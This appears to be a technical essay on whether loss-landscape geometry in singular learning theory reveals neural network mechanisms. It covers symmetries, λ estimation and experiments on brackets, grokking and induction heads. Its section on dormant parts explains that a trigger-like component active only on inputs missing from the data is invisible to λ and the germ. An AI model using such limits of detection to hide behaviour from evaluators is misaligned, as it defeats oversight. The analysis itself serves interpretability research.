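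Mechanisms that have the same geometry in one architecture can have different geometry in another. Graziani (2026), in *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*, considers networks whose hidden units raise their input to a power r. The smallest one computes ba^r x^r. If r = 2, λ is 1/4 where only a is zero and 1/2 where only b is zero, because a is squared and b is not.

Depending on the starting weights, training can also favour one setting of f(x) = bax over the other, for reasons unrelated to their germs. Nurisso and colleagues show that gradient descent with infinitely small steps conserves, at each hidden unit, the sum of the squared incoming weights minus the sum of the squared outgoing weights. For this network, that quantity is a² − b². Training that starts from a = 0.5, b = 0.3 ends at a = 0.4, b = 0, where the signal reaches the hidden unit but not the output.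 Training that starts from a = 0.3, b = 0.5 ends at a = 0, b = 0.4, where the signal does not reach the hidden unit.

Other symmetries change the mechanism less, if at all. Consider a tanh network that computes XOR for inputs x and y equal to 0 or 1:

h₁ = tanh(10x + 10y − 5)

h₂ = tanh(10x + 10y − 15)

output = ½h₁ − ½h₂

The unit h₁ is close to 1 when at least one input is 1, so it computes OR. The unit h₂ is close to 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it computes AND. The network computes "OR but not AND". Reversing the signs of h₁'s weights, bias and outgoing weight leaves the network's output unchanged. But h₁ is now close to 1 only when both inputs are 0, so it computes NOR, and the network computes "neither NOR nor AND". The activations, rounded to the nearest whole number, are as follows.

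| x + y | OR unit | The same unit after the sign flip (NOR) | AND unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Flipping the AND unit as well gives four ways to compute XOR, and swapping the units doubles the number of settings to eight. All eight have the same germ up to a change of coordinates.

Every finding about one of these recipes carries over to the others, although they look like different logic. Forcing the OR unit to 1 has the same effect as forcing the NOR unit to −1, and removing either unit leaves −½h₂. By Kim's test, which is whether findings about one realization hold for another, the sign flip has only changed which activation stands for "true". An interpretability researcher who labels units by the gates they compute would still report different circuits. Classifying the recipes by their shared geometry is arguably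 better in this case than classifying them by gate.

### Dormant parts

Suppose a network computes the right answer g(x) on its data, and someone adds a term that never becomes active there:

f(x) = g(x) + max(0, v·x − 10)

Here x has two coordinates, and every input in the data has length at most 1, so the added term is zero on all the data whenever v has length less than 10. Within that disc, the loss does not depend on v, so its germ is the same at every v, even without a change of coordinates.

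The networks can still behave very differently elsewhere. With v = (0, 0), the added term is zero for every input. With v = (9, 0), it becomes active once the first coordinate exceeds 1.11, and it adds 8 to the output at x = (2, 0). With v = (0, 9), it adds nothing at (2, 0) but adds 8 at (0, 2).

More examples from the same distribution do not distinguish between values of v with length 10 or less. Suppose the prior for v is uniform over some large disc and independent of the other weights, and the data cover the whole unit disc. With enough data, a Bayesian learner rules out every v longer than 10, because those would make some outputs wrong. The posterior over the remaining values stays uniform however much data is added, and about 20% of them activate the extra term at (2, 0).

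This limits what loss geometry can reveal about a model that would act differently outside its training data. If part of the model responds only to situations absent from the data, and no small change of the weights activates that part on the data, then it has no effect on the local geometry and cannot be detected from λ or even from the full germ.

Comparing functions instead of losses does not help if the data stay the same. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) propose a "behavioral loss", the average squared difference between the outputs of an altered network and those of the original. They propose it because two networks can have the same loss but make different mistakes. The behavioral loss separates such networks, but the paper computes it on the training data, so it is just as flat in v.

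Other data would reveal the difference if they included an input that activates the term. If one input in a million were (2, 0), the network with v = (9, 0) would have an average squared error higher by 0.000064, so the loss value alone would distinguish the networks. Choosing such an input is difficult because a part of a network that responds only to one particular sentence would stay inactive through almost any test.

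Whether these networks have different mechanisms depends on what counts as a mechanism. If a mechanism is only what produces the outputs on the data, the dormant term isn't part of it, and the networks all have the same mechanism. If it includes what the network would do with any input, the mechanisms differ, but so do the functions. Under either definition, the networks don't compute the same function by different mechanisms. They still count against the claim that geometry determines mechanism, because under the broader definition the mechanisms differ while the germs are the same.

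#### When the dormant part shares weights

The example kept v separate from the other weights. Real networks reuse their weights, and a dormant part may depend on values that the active part also uses. Let the hidden value be h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and let the network compute

f(x) = bh + max(0, h − 10)

Suppose the correct output is zero for every input in the data, the inputs again have length at most 1, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated with equal variance. While the second term is inactive, the excess loss is proportional to b²(w₁² + w₂²).

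- At b = 1, w = (0, 0), λ is 1. The hidden value is zero for every input, so the second term can never become active.
- At b = 0, w = (9, 0), λ is 1/2. The second term becomes active when x₁ exceeds 1.11.
- At b = 0, w = (0.01, 0), λ is also 1/2. The second term becomes active only when x₁ exceeds 1,000.

Sharing makes the geometry somewhat informative. If λ = 1, both incoming weights are zero, which rules out any response to unusual inputs. But λ = 1/2 doesn't show which inputs would trigger the response. It doesn't even show that any would, because λ is also 1/2 when all three weights are zero.

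Small errors can also activate a part that is normally unused. Murfet and Troiani study a Turing machine that checks whether a string of A's and B's contains an A. It starts in a state called "reject" and moves right past each B. At the first A, it switches to "accept" and stays where it is. Its code has an entry for reading a B in the accepting state, which never happens in a correct run. They ran the machine for two steps on six short strings and counted 30 ways to misread one entry. Of these, 24 never changed the answer when they occurred only once, including a misreading of the unused entry.

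Two misreadings together can make the machine reject a string it should accept. If it wrongly writes a B over the A it has just found, it then reads a B in the accepting state and needs the unused entry, which it must also misread to reject the string. The unused entry therefore affects the loss only through products of small error probabilities, so it appears in the higher-order terms of the germ and not in the curvature. The term max(0, v·x − 10) has no effect at any order, because a small change in v cannot raise v·x to 10.

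That gap can be narrow, though. At v = (9.99, 0), moving v by 0.02 activates the term for inputs close to (1, 0). The germ is unaffected because it depends only on arbitrarily small changes, but a measurement that samples settings at a finite distance could detect the dormant part.

### One number for many germs

λ is a single number, and quite different germs can share it. For example, both

u² + v² and u² + s⁴ + t⁴

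have λ = 1, because 1/2 + 1/2 equals 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4. A network with three separate outputs and a target of zero can produce either one. If the first two outputs are ux and vx and the third weight has no effect, the excess loss is proportional to the first expression. If the outputs are ux, s²x and t²x, it is proportional to the second.

Both germs also have multiplicity 1, so a Bayesian learner's relative preference between them does not change as data accumulate. With all three weights between −1 and 1, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum is about 6.28ε for the first germ and 5.82ε for the second, so the ratio stays near 1.08 for every small ε.

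The two networks respond differently to errors in their weights. Changing v by 0.1 in the first network adds 0.01 to the excess loss, while changing s by 0.1 in the second adds 0.0001. Lžičař calls directions like s "protected" because a small error there has no first-order effect on the output. Whether this makes the mechanisms different depends on how detailed the description is. Both networks output zero, but the second uses the weights s and t twice each, and findings about one network's tolerance of small errors do not carry over to the other.

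The full germ separates these two networks. In the first, the loss curves in two independent directions, and in the second it curves in only one. No change of coordinates alters that count. Using the count together with λ therefore distinguishes these two networks, but it doesn't distinguish germs in general. The germ u² + s⁶ + t⁶ + z⁶ has one curved direction, λ = 1 and multiplicity 1, as does u² + s⁴ + t⁴. These germs still differ, because along the other directions the loss rises as a sixth power in the first and as a fourth power in the second.

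λ also omits what happens at the tolerances that matter in practice. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest computing the exponent at a chosen tolerance ε instead of taking the limit. Their example is the loss c²w² + w⁴ with a small c. For c = 0.1, the exponent is 0.26 at ε = 10⁻², 0.36 at 10⁻⁴ and 0.50 at 10⁻⁶. A plain w² gives 0.50 at every tolerance. In this case the full germ would not help, since a smooth change of coordinates near zero turns c²w² + w⁴ into w². A network trained to a loss of about 10⁻² would behave like a quartic minimum, whatever its germ. The price is that a nonlinear change of coordinates, such as the one that turns c²w² + w⁴ into w², can alter the exponent at a fixed tolerance, though not the limit.

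### Ordinary minima

The full germ can fail to distinguish mechanisms in a more common case. Suppose that, near a parameter setting, the parameters can change in some directions without affecting the function, and the loss curves upwards in all the others. Suitable coordinates then turn the excess loss into a sum of squares. Any two such settings with the same number of squares and the same number of flat directions have equivalent germs, even if the networks use different mechanisms.

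Graziani proves a version of this for networks whose activation is a power. A setting is "good" if its function can vary in d independent ways, where d is the number of parameters minus the dimension of the architecture's symmetries. At a good setting, the map from parameters to functions is equivalent to one that drops some of the coordinates, so λ is d/2 and the multiplicity is 1. Graziani also shows that λ is not lower merely because the set of computable functions crosses itself, even though several unrelated settings compute the function at a crossing. In one example, the settings that compute the function (complex weights included) form three families that no symmetry of the architecture connects. All of these settings are good, d is 8 and λ is 4. Where the function can vary in only r independent ways, with r below d, λ is at most (d + r)/4, which is less than d/2.

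Ramakrishnan's two ReLU networks illustrate the same problem, using mechanisms that one can inspect. The networks agree on every input, but at x = y = 0 all three hidden units are off in the first and on in the second. Removing any one unit therefore changes the second network's output at that point but not the first's. Reordering or rescaling the units cannot remove this difference.

Each network has 13 parameters and three rescalings that leave its function unchanged. If the inputs fill the square from −3 to 3 on each axis and the loss is squared error, small parameter changes can alter the function in ten independent ways at both settings. Around each setting the loss rises like a sum of ten squares, so λ is 5 for both, and a finer coordinate-free invariant would not separate them either.

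The two networks have different values of λ on other data. Suppose both inputs lie between −0.5 and 0.5. In the first network, all three units are off for every input and stay off after any small parameter change, so only the output bias can affect the outputs, and λ is 1/2. In the second network, all three units are on. Its output is a plane whose height and two slopes can all vary, so λ is 3/2. The networks still compute the same function on these inputs, so λ distinguishes them even though their losses are equal. The earlier tie between them depended on the data, unlike the symmetry between a and b in bax. This is a reason to measure λ on several data distributions, as some researchers do with trained networks.

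### Hidden states

A mechanism includes intermediate values as well as outputs, and the intermediate values can differ without affecting how the outputs respond to changes in the weights. Murfet and Troiani compare their machine for detecting an A with one that an earlier random search found. Their machine leaves the string unchanged. The other erases each symbol as it reads it, and after finding an A it moves left instead of staying put. The two machines finish in different places but give the same answers on the six test strings.

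Murfet and Troiani consider a single error, in which the machine reads an A but fails to switch to the accepting state. In both machines, one such error at the wrong moment makes the answer wrong for the string BA but for none of the other five strings. They calculate that the loss behaves like w²/6 in this direction for both machines, so λ is 1/2 for both despite the difference in their hidden states.

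That result concerns one direction out of 30, and the two rule tables show that another direction does separate the machines. Suppose the machine can misread only the entry for reading an A in the accepting state. The first machine stays on the A it has found and uses this entry on its second step, so λ is again 1/2. The second machine has moved left onto a blank square and never uses the entry, so λ is 0. Murfet and Troiani prove a general theorem for a fixed universal machine, fixed inputs and a fixed number of steps. They use a polynomial in place of the loss, and under these conditions the machine's code affects its expansion only through the number of error patterns that make each answer wrong, so hidden states affect the geometry only if they change those numbers.

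Two different mechanisms can have the same loss geometry at every parameter setting. Suppose one device multiplies two positive numbers x and y, then scales the product by an adjustable weight w. Another works like a slide rule, adding the logarithms of x, y and w and converting the sum back. Both output wxy for every positive w, so they have the same parameter-function map, and their losses have the same germ at every setting, for any data and any measure of error. Yet by any reasonable description the mechanisms differ, since one multiplies and the other adds. The same change to a stored value can therefore affect their outputs differently. For x = 2, y = 3 and w = 1, adding 0.1 to the stored product in the first device gives 6.1, while adding 0.1 to the stored sum of the logarithms of x and y in the second gives about 6.63.

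Lžičař defines two implementation charts as equivalent to first order if they permit the same first-order changes in the predictions. The two devices are equivalent by this definition as long as only w can change. Their hidden difference is in the fixed steps around w, which a chart with w as its only coordinate does not vary.

The two devices have different loss geometry when the stored value can vary. If a fault adds δ to the stored value, the multiplier computes w(xy + δ) and the slide rule computes we^δ xy. In the multiplier, changing δ shifts all the outputs by the same amount, while changing w scales them, and these effects are independent if xy varies across the data. In the slide rule, δ only scales the outputs, which w already does. If the loss is squared error and the correct output is xy, λ is 1 for the multiplier and 1/2 for the slide rule.

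## Measurements on trained networks

The values of λ in the examples so far came from algebra. A trained network has far too many weights for that, so researchers estimate λ by sampling. They start at the trained weights, move at random through nearby settings with low loss, and record how much higher the loss is on average than at the trained weights.

### Estimating λ by sampling

Near a minimum, the volume of settings with excess loss K below ε shrinks like ε^λ. If we sample settings with probability proportional to exp(−tK), where t is large, the average of K is about λ/t, so multiplying it by t gives an estimate of λ. For K = w², the samples are normally distributed with variance 1/(2t), so t times the average of w² is 1/2. For K = w⁴, the same calculation gives 1/4.

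For a network with trained weights w* and n training examples, the estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average of L_n over the samples − L_n(w*))

Here nβ replaces t. Watanabe proved that the estimate is right on average for large n if β is proportional to 1/log n. With n = 10,000 examples and β = 1/log n, nβ is about 1,086.

The samples have to stay near w*, or the estimate would reflect some other part of the landscape. Lau and colleagues, who proposed this estimator in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, therefore added a penalty of ½γ‖w − w*‖² to make distant weights less likely. They drew the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step moves the weights slightly to reduce the loss on a random batch of examples, pulls them slightly back towards w*, and adds random noise.

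If the excess loss in some direction is cw², that direction adds exactly 1/2 to λ whatever the value of c, but the pull towards w* reduces its contribution to the estimate to tc/(2tc + γ). One experiment in Wang and Murfet's *Patterning* (2026) uses t = 100 and γ = 500. With those settings, directions with c = 100, 1 and 0.01 add 0.49, 0.14 and 0.002 to the estimate. In practice, the estimate is a soft count of the directions in which the loss curves steeply compared with γ/t. It depends on the scale of the weights, so Dinh and colleagues' objection to measures of flatness applies to the estimate, though not to λ.

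### Checking the estimates where λ is known

Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, tested the estimator on deep linear networks, which multiply the input by one matrix after another with no curve σ in between. These networks can compute only linear functions, but settings that compute the same function can have different values of λ. For example, in a network of two 2 × 2 matrices with independently varying inputs and a target of zero, λ is 2 if the first layer copies both inputs and the second layer's weights are all zero. It is 3/2 if the first layer passes on only the first input and the second layer reads only the second.

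For larger networks, recent theorems give the exact λ at any optimal setting. Hitchcock and Hoogland generated "special" settings, which have the lowest λ of all settings that compute the target function, in networks with about 100,000 to 100 million parameters. They generated "generic" settings only in networks with up to about 10,000 parameters, because finding the exact λ of a generic setting requires solving a series of integer optimisation problems. They then compared SGLD with four other samplers.

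Every sampler gave the right answer on average at some step size, but many runs of plain SGLD diverged at the step sizes where its average was accurate. Two variants that adapt the step to each weight, based on the optimisers RMSProp and Adam, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and ranked pairs of networks correctly more often.

The errors also depended on how degenerate the setting was. SGLD's estimates were accurate at generic settings but consistently too low at special ones, while the estimates from the RMSProp and Adam variants were consistently too high at generic settings. If the same biases hold elsewhere, comparing a generic and a special setting with the same function would tend to preserve the order of their λ values but exaggerate the gap.

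No theorem guarantees these results. The standard proofs that SGLD converges assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance, but the loss of an N-layer linear network is a polynomial of degree 2N, which violates this assumption for N ≥ 2. The evidence for accuracy is therefore empirical and comes from linear networks. For a small language model, whose true λ is unknown, Hitchcock and Hoogland could compare only the consistency of the samplers. When the step size was too large, the RMSProp variant failed visibly, but SGLD could return plausible wrong estimates.

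### Two rules for matching brackets

Wang and Murfet tried to control which of two algorithms a network learns by changing the algorithms' λ values. They used an earlier task from Li and colleagues, in which small transformers read up to 40 round brackets and decide whether the sequence is correctly nested, as in (()) but not )(.

The training data contain 100,000 correct sequences and 100,000 incorrect ones, but every incorrect one has unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Two rules therefore fit the data perfectly:

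- Nested accepts a sequence only if every closing bracket matches an earlier opening one.
- Equal-Count accepts any sequence with as many opening as closing brackets.

The Nested and Equal-Count rules give different answers for sequences like )(, which the training data leave out. These make up about 12% of all sequences of length 40. Nested gets them all right and Equal-Count gets them all wrong, so a network's accuracy on them shows which rule it follows.

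To find out which examples affect λ, Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities, which Baker and colleagues introduced for neural networks in 2025. A susceptibility is the rate at which an average over the sampled weights changes as more of an example is added to the data. It equals a covariance that can be computed from weights sampled using the original data, so it doesn't require retraining. Here, an example's susceptibility measures how much λ at a given solution would rise or fall if the data contained more of that example.

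To steer training toward Nested, we compute the smallest change in the data that lowers λ at Nested and raises it at Equal-Count. If the two solutions' susceptibilities are uncorrelated and equally large overall, this change weights each example by the difference between its two susceptibilities.

Wang and Murfet measured 1,024 examples on 30 trained networks and compared the three networks most accurate on the withheld sequences (about 91%) with the three least accurate (11%, 0.1% and 0%). The examples with the largest differences were of two kinds. "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, such as (()))). "Almost equal" sequences have two more brackets of one kind than the other and, read from left to right, mostly have more closing than opening brackets so far. The almost nested sequences have high susceptibilities at Nested, and the almost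 equal sequences have high susceptibilities at Equal-Count.

They made two new training sets by replacing some incorrect sequences with one kind or the other. Both rules still classify every example correctly. They then estimated λ for 15 of the original networks on each set, and trained 100 new networks on each. The paper plots the λ estimates but doesn't list their values, so the table gives their direction and relative size.

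| Training data | Estimated λ at Nested | Estimated λ at Equal-Count | Mean accuracy of new networks on withheld sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | baseline | baseline | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" | much higher | about the same | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" | much lower | slightly lower | 0.497 |

The original data produced mostly Equal-Count networks and some Nested ones. With more "almost nested" sequences, all 100 networks learned Equal-Count, and with more "almost equal" sequences, more networks learned Nested than on the original data. The mean accuracies only roughly indicate how many networks learned each rule, because a network may not follow either rule exactly.

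The result for "almost nested" data matches the prediction well. For "almost equal" data, Wang and Murfet expected λ to rise at Equal-Count, but it fell everywhere, and most at Nested. The gap in λ still moved in favour of Nested, as they predicted, but for a different reason. They suggest that the calculation, which holds for tiny changes in the data, may fail for changes this large.

λ may not be the whole explanation either. A half-learned nesting rule might easily get (()))) wrong, whereas counting rejects it at once, so these sequences could steer training towards Equal-Count whatever they do to λ. Adding equally many sequences that should not affect the gap in λ would help to tell the two explanations apart.

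The losses might not be equal either, since two networks can classify every sequence correctly with different confidence. With 200,000 examples, a difference in loss of 0.0001 per example changes the free energy by 20, as much as a difference of 1.6 in λ.

The experiment shows that λ responds to a difference between two functions that agree on the training data but not on all inputs. Wang and Murfet identified each network's rule from its answers to withheld sequences, not from its internal workings. The experiment would not reveal whether two networks that both follow Nested check nesting in different ways.

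### Memorising and generalising

In grokking, a network fits its training examples early, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then abruptly improves on them. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) interpret this as a move from a memorising solution with high λ to a generalising one with lower λ.

One study examined addition modulo a prime p in a network with one layer of K hidden units, each of which squares its input. The main experiment used p = 53 and K = 1,024, and trained the network from 100 random starting points. The estimated λ rose to a peak and then fell. During the fall, accuracy on new pairs of numbers rose sharply while training accuracy stayed the same. Although the estimates used only training data, they carried information about generalisation that training accuracy did not.

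Because of the pull towards w*, the estimate λ̂ could have been tracking changes in curvature rather than in λ. Cullen and colleagues therefore also estimated the sum of all the curvatures. This sum moved with λ̂ until the network had generalised, then rose while λ̂ kept falling, which is some evidence that λ̂ was not just measuring overall sharpness.

Cullen and colleagues also derived formulas for λ, but these do not show that the generalising solution has the lower value. For the memorising solution, they froze the first layer at its random starting weights and let only the second layer vary, which puts λ between ½p(2p − 1) and ½pK. For the generalising solution, they let both layers vary and assumed a generic setting, which gives λ = ½K(3p − 1). With p = 53 and K = 1,024, λ is about 2,783 to 27,136 for memorising and 80,896 for generalising.

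The formulas put the two solutions in the wrong order because they allow different changes to the network. The generalising value is also too high for this task. It would require the outputs to vary in 161,792 independent ways, but 53 outputs on 2,809 pairs of numbers can vary in at most 148,877. Cullen and colleagues describe this value as a reference that trained networks may fall below, for example if many hidden units duplicate one another. By their formula, λ falls below the top of the memorising range only if the network uses at most 343 distinct units. In their experiments, the final λ̂ grew linearly with both p and K, as expected from the formula.

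As in the bracket experiment, the two solutions agree only on the training data. The memorising network has a high loss on the full set of pairs, so the average loss over all pairs would distinguish them without any measure of geometry. Cullen and colleagues also distinguished the solutions by their accuracy on new pairs, and did not independently work out how either one computed its answers.

### Finer probes

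A single λ describes the whole network on the whole data distribution. In 2024, George Wang and colleagues proposed refined coefficients, which are measured by varying only some of the weights or by computing the loss on a chosen part of the data.

The refined λ, which is computed by varying only some of the weights, can distinguish settings that have the same full λ because of a symmetry. In the model f(x) = bax with a target of zero, the full λ is 1/2 whether a or b is the zero weight. If we vary only a and hold b fixed at 1, the loss is a², so the refined λ is 1/2. If b is fixed at 0, the loss does not depend on a, so the refined λ is 0. The two values differ because the symmetry exchanges a and b, but the refined λ is computed for a alone.

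The same feature can produce differences that do not matter. If two networks differ only in the order of their hidden units, the refined λ of "unit 1" can differ between them. To avoid this, one has to match the units first or compare the whole collection of values regardless of order.

The choice of input data can also help distinguish mechanisms. Ramakrishnan's two ReLU networks have the same λ when the inputs fill a large square, but λ values of 1/2 and 3/2 when the inputs lie close to zero.

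Both kinds of refinement still use an average loss, so they miss how different examples depend on the weights. Suppose the data consist of two equally common examples and that two networks each have weights u and v:

- In network P, the loss is u² on example 1 and v² on example 2.
- In network Q, the loss is ½(u² + v²) on each example.

The average loss is ½(u² + v²) for both networks, so their loss landscapes are identical everywhere. Both have λ = 1, and each weight has a refined λ of 1/2. However, each weight in P is used for only one example, while both weights in Q are used for both examples.

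*The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) proposes a measurement that distinguishes P from Q. The loss kernel of two examples is the covariance of their losses over weights sampled near the trained setting, as in estimating λ. In P, u and v vary independently, so the covariance between examples 1 and 2 is zero. In Q, the two losses always rise and fall together, so the covariance is positive.

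Susceptibilities also distinguish P from Q. Here they measure how changing the proportions of the examples affects the extra loss caused by varying one component of the network, such as the weight u, with everything else fixed. In P, adding more of example 1 makes the loss steeper in u, so samples of u stay closer to zero and this extra loss falls. Adding more of example 2 has the opposite effect. In Q, the two examples have the same loss at every parameter setting, so changing their proportions has no effect and both susceptibilities are zero.

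However, neither probe can detect every difference in mechanism. In f(x) = bax, exchanging a and b preserves the loss on every example and all distances between settings, so the loss kernel is the same whether a or b is the zero weight. A dormant part has no effect on the kernel for training examples. One could compute the kernel for an input that activates the part, but the network's output on that input would already reveal the part.

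Adam and colleagues proved that the covariance between two tasks is zero if the tasks use separate sets of weights, and tested this on a transformer trained on both addition and division modulo 97. The two tasks had different input symbols, which encouraged the network to learn them separately. Across 10,000 inputs, covariances were close to zero between an addition and a division and much larger within a task. Plotting the inputs by the similarity of their losses gave two main clusters, one for each task, and a small third cluster for divisions of zero.

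The converse of the theorem is false, because zero covariance does not imply that two tasks use separate weights. If the loss is (u + v)² on one task and (u − v)² on the other, the covariance is zero, but both tasks use both weights. Adam and colleagues do not claim to know how their network adds and divides, and they warn that real networks may seldom keep mechanisms in separate weights. Their experiment also compares two tasks inside one network, so it does not directly test whether the kernel could distinguish two networks that compute the same function.

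Baker and colleagues tested susceptibilities against the induction circuit, a mechanism that researchers can identify by other means. Transformers often develop this circuit, which continues repeated text. Some attention heads record which token came before each token, and later heads use this to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. A standard score measures how strongly a head attends in this way. In a language model with 3 million parameters and 16 heads, the second-largest source of variation in the susceptibilities distinguished the circuit's heads from the others.

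Wang and Murfet used that pattern to choose which tokens to reweight in training. They gave the tokens most associated with the circuit a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four networks for each weight. With weight 0, the circuit almost entirely failed to form. With weight 1, networks usually had one induction head and sometimes two, and with weight 4 they often had three. The tokens identified using susceptibilities therefore matter for the circuit, although it is unsurprising that a network does not learn to continue repeated text when training ignores it.

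In that experiment, the evidence for the mechanism came from attention patterns, not loss geometry. But the networks did not compute the same function, and those without the circuit had the highest loss on the original data.

A direct test would compare trained networks that compute the same function on every input but have been shown, without using the geometry, to have different mechanisms. None of these experiments on trained networks does this. Lžičař's transformers come close, but they were produced by a compiler instead of by training. Hitchcock and Hoogland also used networks that agree on every input, but these were linear networks whose weights they constructed to have known values of λ, and they did not study the networks' mechanisms.

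Levine poses an open problem whose answer would provide part of such a test. The network is like the one Cullen and colleagues studied, but the loss is averaged over every pair of numbers, so all perfect solutions compute the same function on the data. In some of these solutions, each useful hidden unit responds to a single frequency around the circle of numbers. Levine asks whether, within a fixed region around one of these single-frequency solutions, every perfect solution with the lowest λ must also have this form. The smallest interesting case is addition modulo 5 with nine hidden units. If another kind of solution had the same lowest λ, λ could not distinguish the two mechanisms.

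### Gradient training and the posterior

Even with a perfect estimate of λ, we could predict only what a Bayesian learner would do. Watanabe's theorem gives the weight of each region in the posterior, but training follows the gradient from one starting point to one final set of parameters, and no theorem shows that it reaches each region as often as the posterior would predict.

There are reasons to expect some agreement between training and the Bayesian posterior. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a random batch of examples, which makes its path noisy. Cullen and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Mandt and colleagues, which shows that with a constant step size this path can often approximate sampling from a version of the posterior. Levine cites Khan and Rue, who derive SGD and many other optimisers as approximations to a single Bayesian rule. Wang and Murfet cite the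 2021 study "Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost". Wang and Murfet call the link a hypothesis and count their own bracket experiment as evidence for it, since training responded to the new data as the posterior calculation predicted.

If a network fits every example exactly under squared error, the gradient is zero on every batch, so SGD has no noise there and the weights stop moving, unless there is weight decay or another added force. A sampler such as SGLD adds its own noise and keeps moving among weight settings that compute the same function. The posterior may therefore favour the settings with lower λ while SGD stays at whichever one it reached first.

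The bracket experiment also gives some evidence against close agreement. With 200,000 examples and equal losses, a solution whose λ is lower by 1 should be favored by about 200,000 to 1, ignoring constants. Training on the original data produced both kinds of network. If a mean accuracy of 0.310 means that 31 networks in 100 learned Nested, the odds were only about 2.2 to 1, which corresponds to a difference in λ of 0.07. Two different algorithms in a transformer would have λ values that close only by coincidence. It seems more likely that the random starting weights and the order of the data largely determined which rule each network learned. Training made only five passes through the data, so the networks may have had little chance to switch rules.

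Watanabe's formula has a similar mismatch with grokking, because it describes what happens as the number of examples grows, while in grokking the examples stay the same and only training time increases. Cullen and colleagues therefore use λ to identify which solution the posterior would favour, and treat when the network reaches it as a question of training dynamics. In their experiments, the network reached the memorising solution first and stayed near it for a long time.

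Levine describes how Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved the equations of gradient training for deep linear networks whose starting weights are small and suitably aligned. These networks learn the parts of the target map one at a time, strongest first, and pause before each part near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. The usual definition of λ does not apply there, because the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε above the saddle's does not shrink to zero with ε. Levine suggests using the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below, but whether the resulting number predicts anything about the path of training is an open problem.

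## Identity, correspondence and explanation

Suppose researchers found that trained networks computing the same function always had different loss geometry when their mechanisms differed. This would show that mechanism and geometry are correlated, but not why. Writers on singular learning theory call the geometry a "reflection" or an "encoding" of internal structure, words that can express claims of very different strength.

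### Five claims that sound alike

Someone who connects a network's internal structure with its loss geometry might mean any of the following, listed roughly from strongest to weakest:

- The internal structure is the geometry. Whatever is true of one must then be true of the other, as with water and H₂O.
- The internal structure is isomorphic to the geometry. This requires a two-way dictionary, in which each feature of the structure has exactly one counterpart in the geometry, and the reverse.
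- A structure-preserving map leads from programs to geometries. Such a map can lose information, but it must respect relations. Sorting whole numbers into odd and even, for example, loses nearly everything about a number, yet the parity of a sum still follows from the parities of its terms.
- The same facts fix both. This requires only that the weights, the architecture and the task together settle what the mechanism is and what the geometry is.
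- The two are correlated, so networks with one kind of mechanism tend to have one kind of geometry.

The claim about shared facts is nearly trivial, because the weights, architecture and task determine almost everything about a network, including how many of its weights are negative. A correlation can be trivial too. Murfet and Troiani point out that for many ways of turning programs into points in a continuous space, λ will be related to program length simply because unused bits of code don't affect the loss. They expect no deeper relation in most of these spaces, since a small change in the parameters need not correspond to any meaningful disturbance of the running program.

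They claim that their own construction is "a structure preserving map from programs to singularities", and they also call it a homomorphism. In algebra, a homomorphism preserves particular operations, as parity preserves addition. One of their examples comes close to this. Suppose a machine handles strings that start with A using one part of its code and strings that start with B using another, so that an error in one part never affects a string the other part handles. Apart from the entries that choose the branch, the loss is then a sum of two separate losses, and the λ values add. Joining two programs by a branch therefore corresponds to adding their losses. In another example, the loss of a machine that corrects its own errors as it runs lacks many low-order terms, which puts an upper limit on λ.

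Murfet and Troiani acknowledge that nobody has a general definition of a program's internal structure, so they cannot prove that their map preserves all of it. They prove a narrower result, that every term in the expansion of a polynomial standing in for the loss can be written using counts of the error patterns that make the answer wrong. They use examples to argue that these error patterns reflect internal structure, and the extension to neural networks is a hypothesis. They also do not claim an isomorphism. Every term has a computational meaning in a formal sense, but their intuition is that calling all of the geometry meaningful is too strong.

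Murfet put the link more simply when he told Filan, in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, "Different kinds of solutions have different kinds of degeneracy." As a strict rule, this would require more than a structure-preserving map, because it would forbid two kinds of solution from sharing a kind of degeneracy. The network f(x) = bax is a counterexample. The statement may well be true as a generalisation about typical networks, but that is a claim about correlation and needs evidence from many trained networks.

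### The identity theory and the argument against it

Philosophers of mind have already argued over the strongest claim on the list. U. T. Place, in *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), and J. J. C. Smart, in *Sensations and Brain Processes* (1959), argued that sensations are identical to brain processes, in the way that lightning is an electrical discharge. This was not a claim about what words mean, since people talked about lightning for thousands of years without knowing anything about electricity.

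Smart considered the objection that an after-image can be yellowish-orange although nothing in the brain is. He replied that the brain process is identical to the experience of having an after-image, and that this experience has no colour. A similar objection applies to loss geometry, because a mechanism takes time to run and a germ does not. The best reply is probably to claim only that kinds of mechanism are kinds of germ, not that a running process is a germ. Two networks would then share a mechanism exactly when their germs are of the same kind.

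Putnam's objection from multiple realizability attacks identities between kinds. In steps, it runs as follows:

1. If pain is the same kind of state as brain state B, then every creature in pain is in state B.
2. Some creatures are in pain without being in state B.
3. Therefore pain is not the same kind of state as B.

If the octopus is only possible, not actual, the first premise has to cover possible creatures too. Place and Smart thought the identity merely happened to be true, so they could reply that a merely possible octopus doesn't refute it. Saul Kripke later argued that such identities are necessary if they are true at all, and on that view a possible octopus is enough to refute the identity.

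Defenders of the identity theory can dispute the second premise by setting strict criteria for what counts as a different realization. Or they can divide pain into narrower kinds, so that human pain is one brain state and octopus pain is another.

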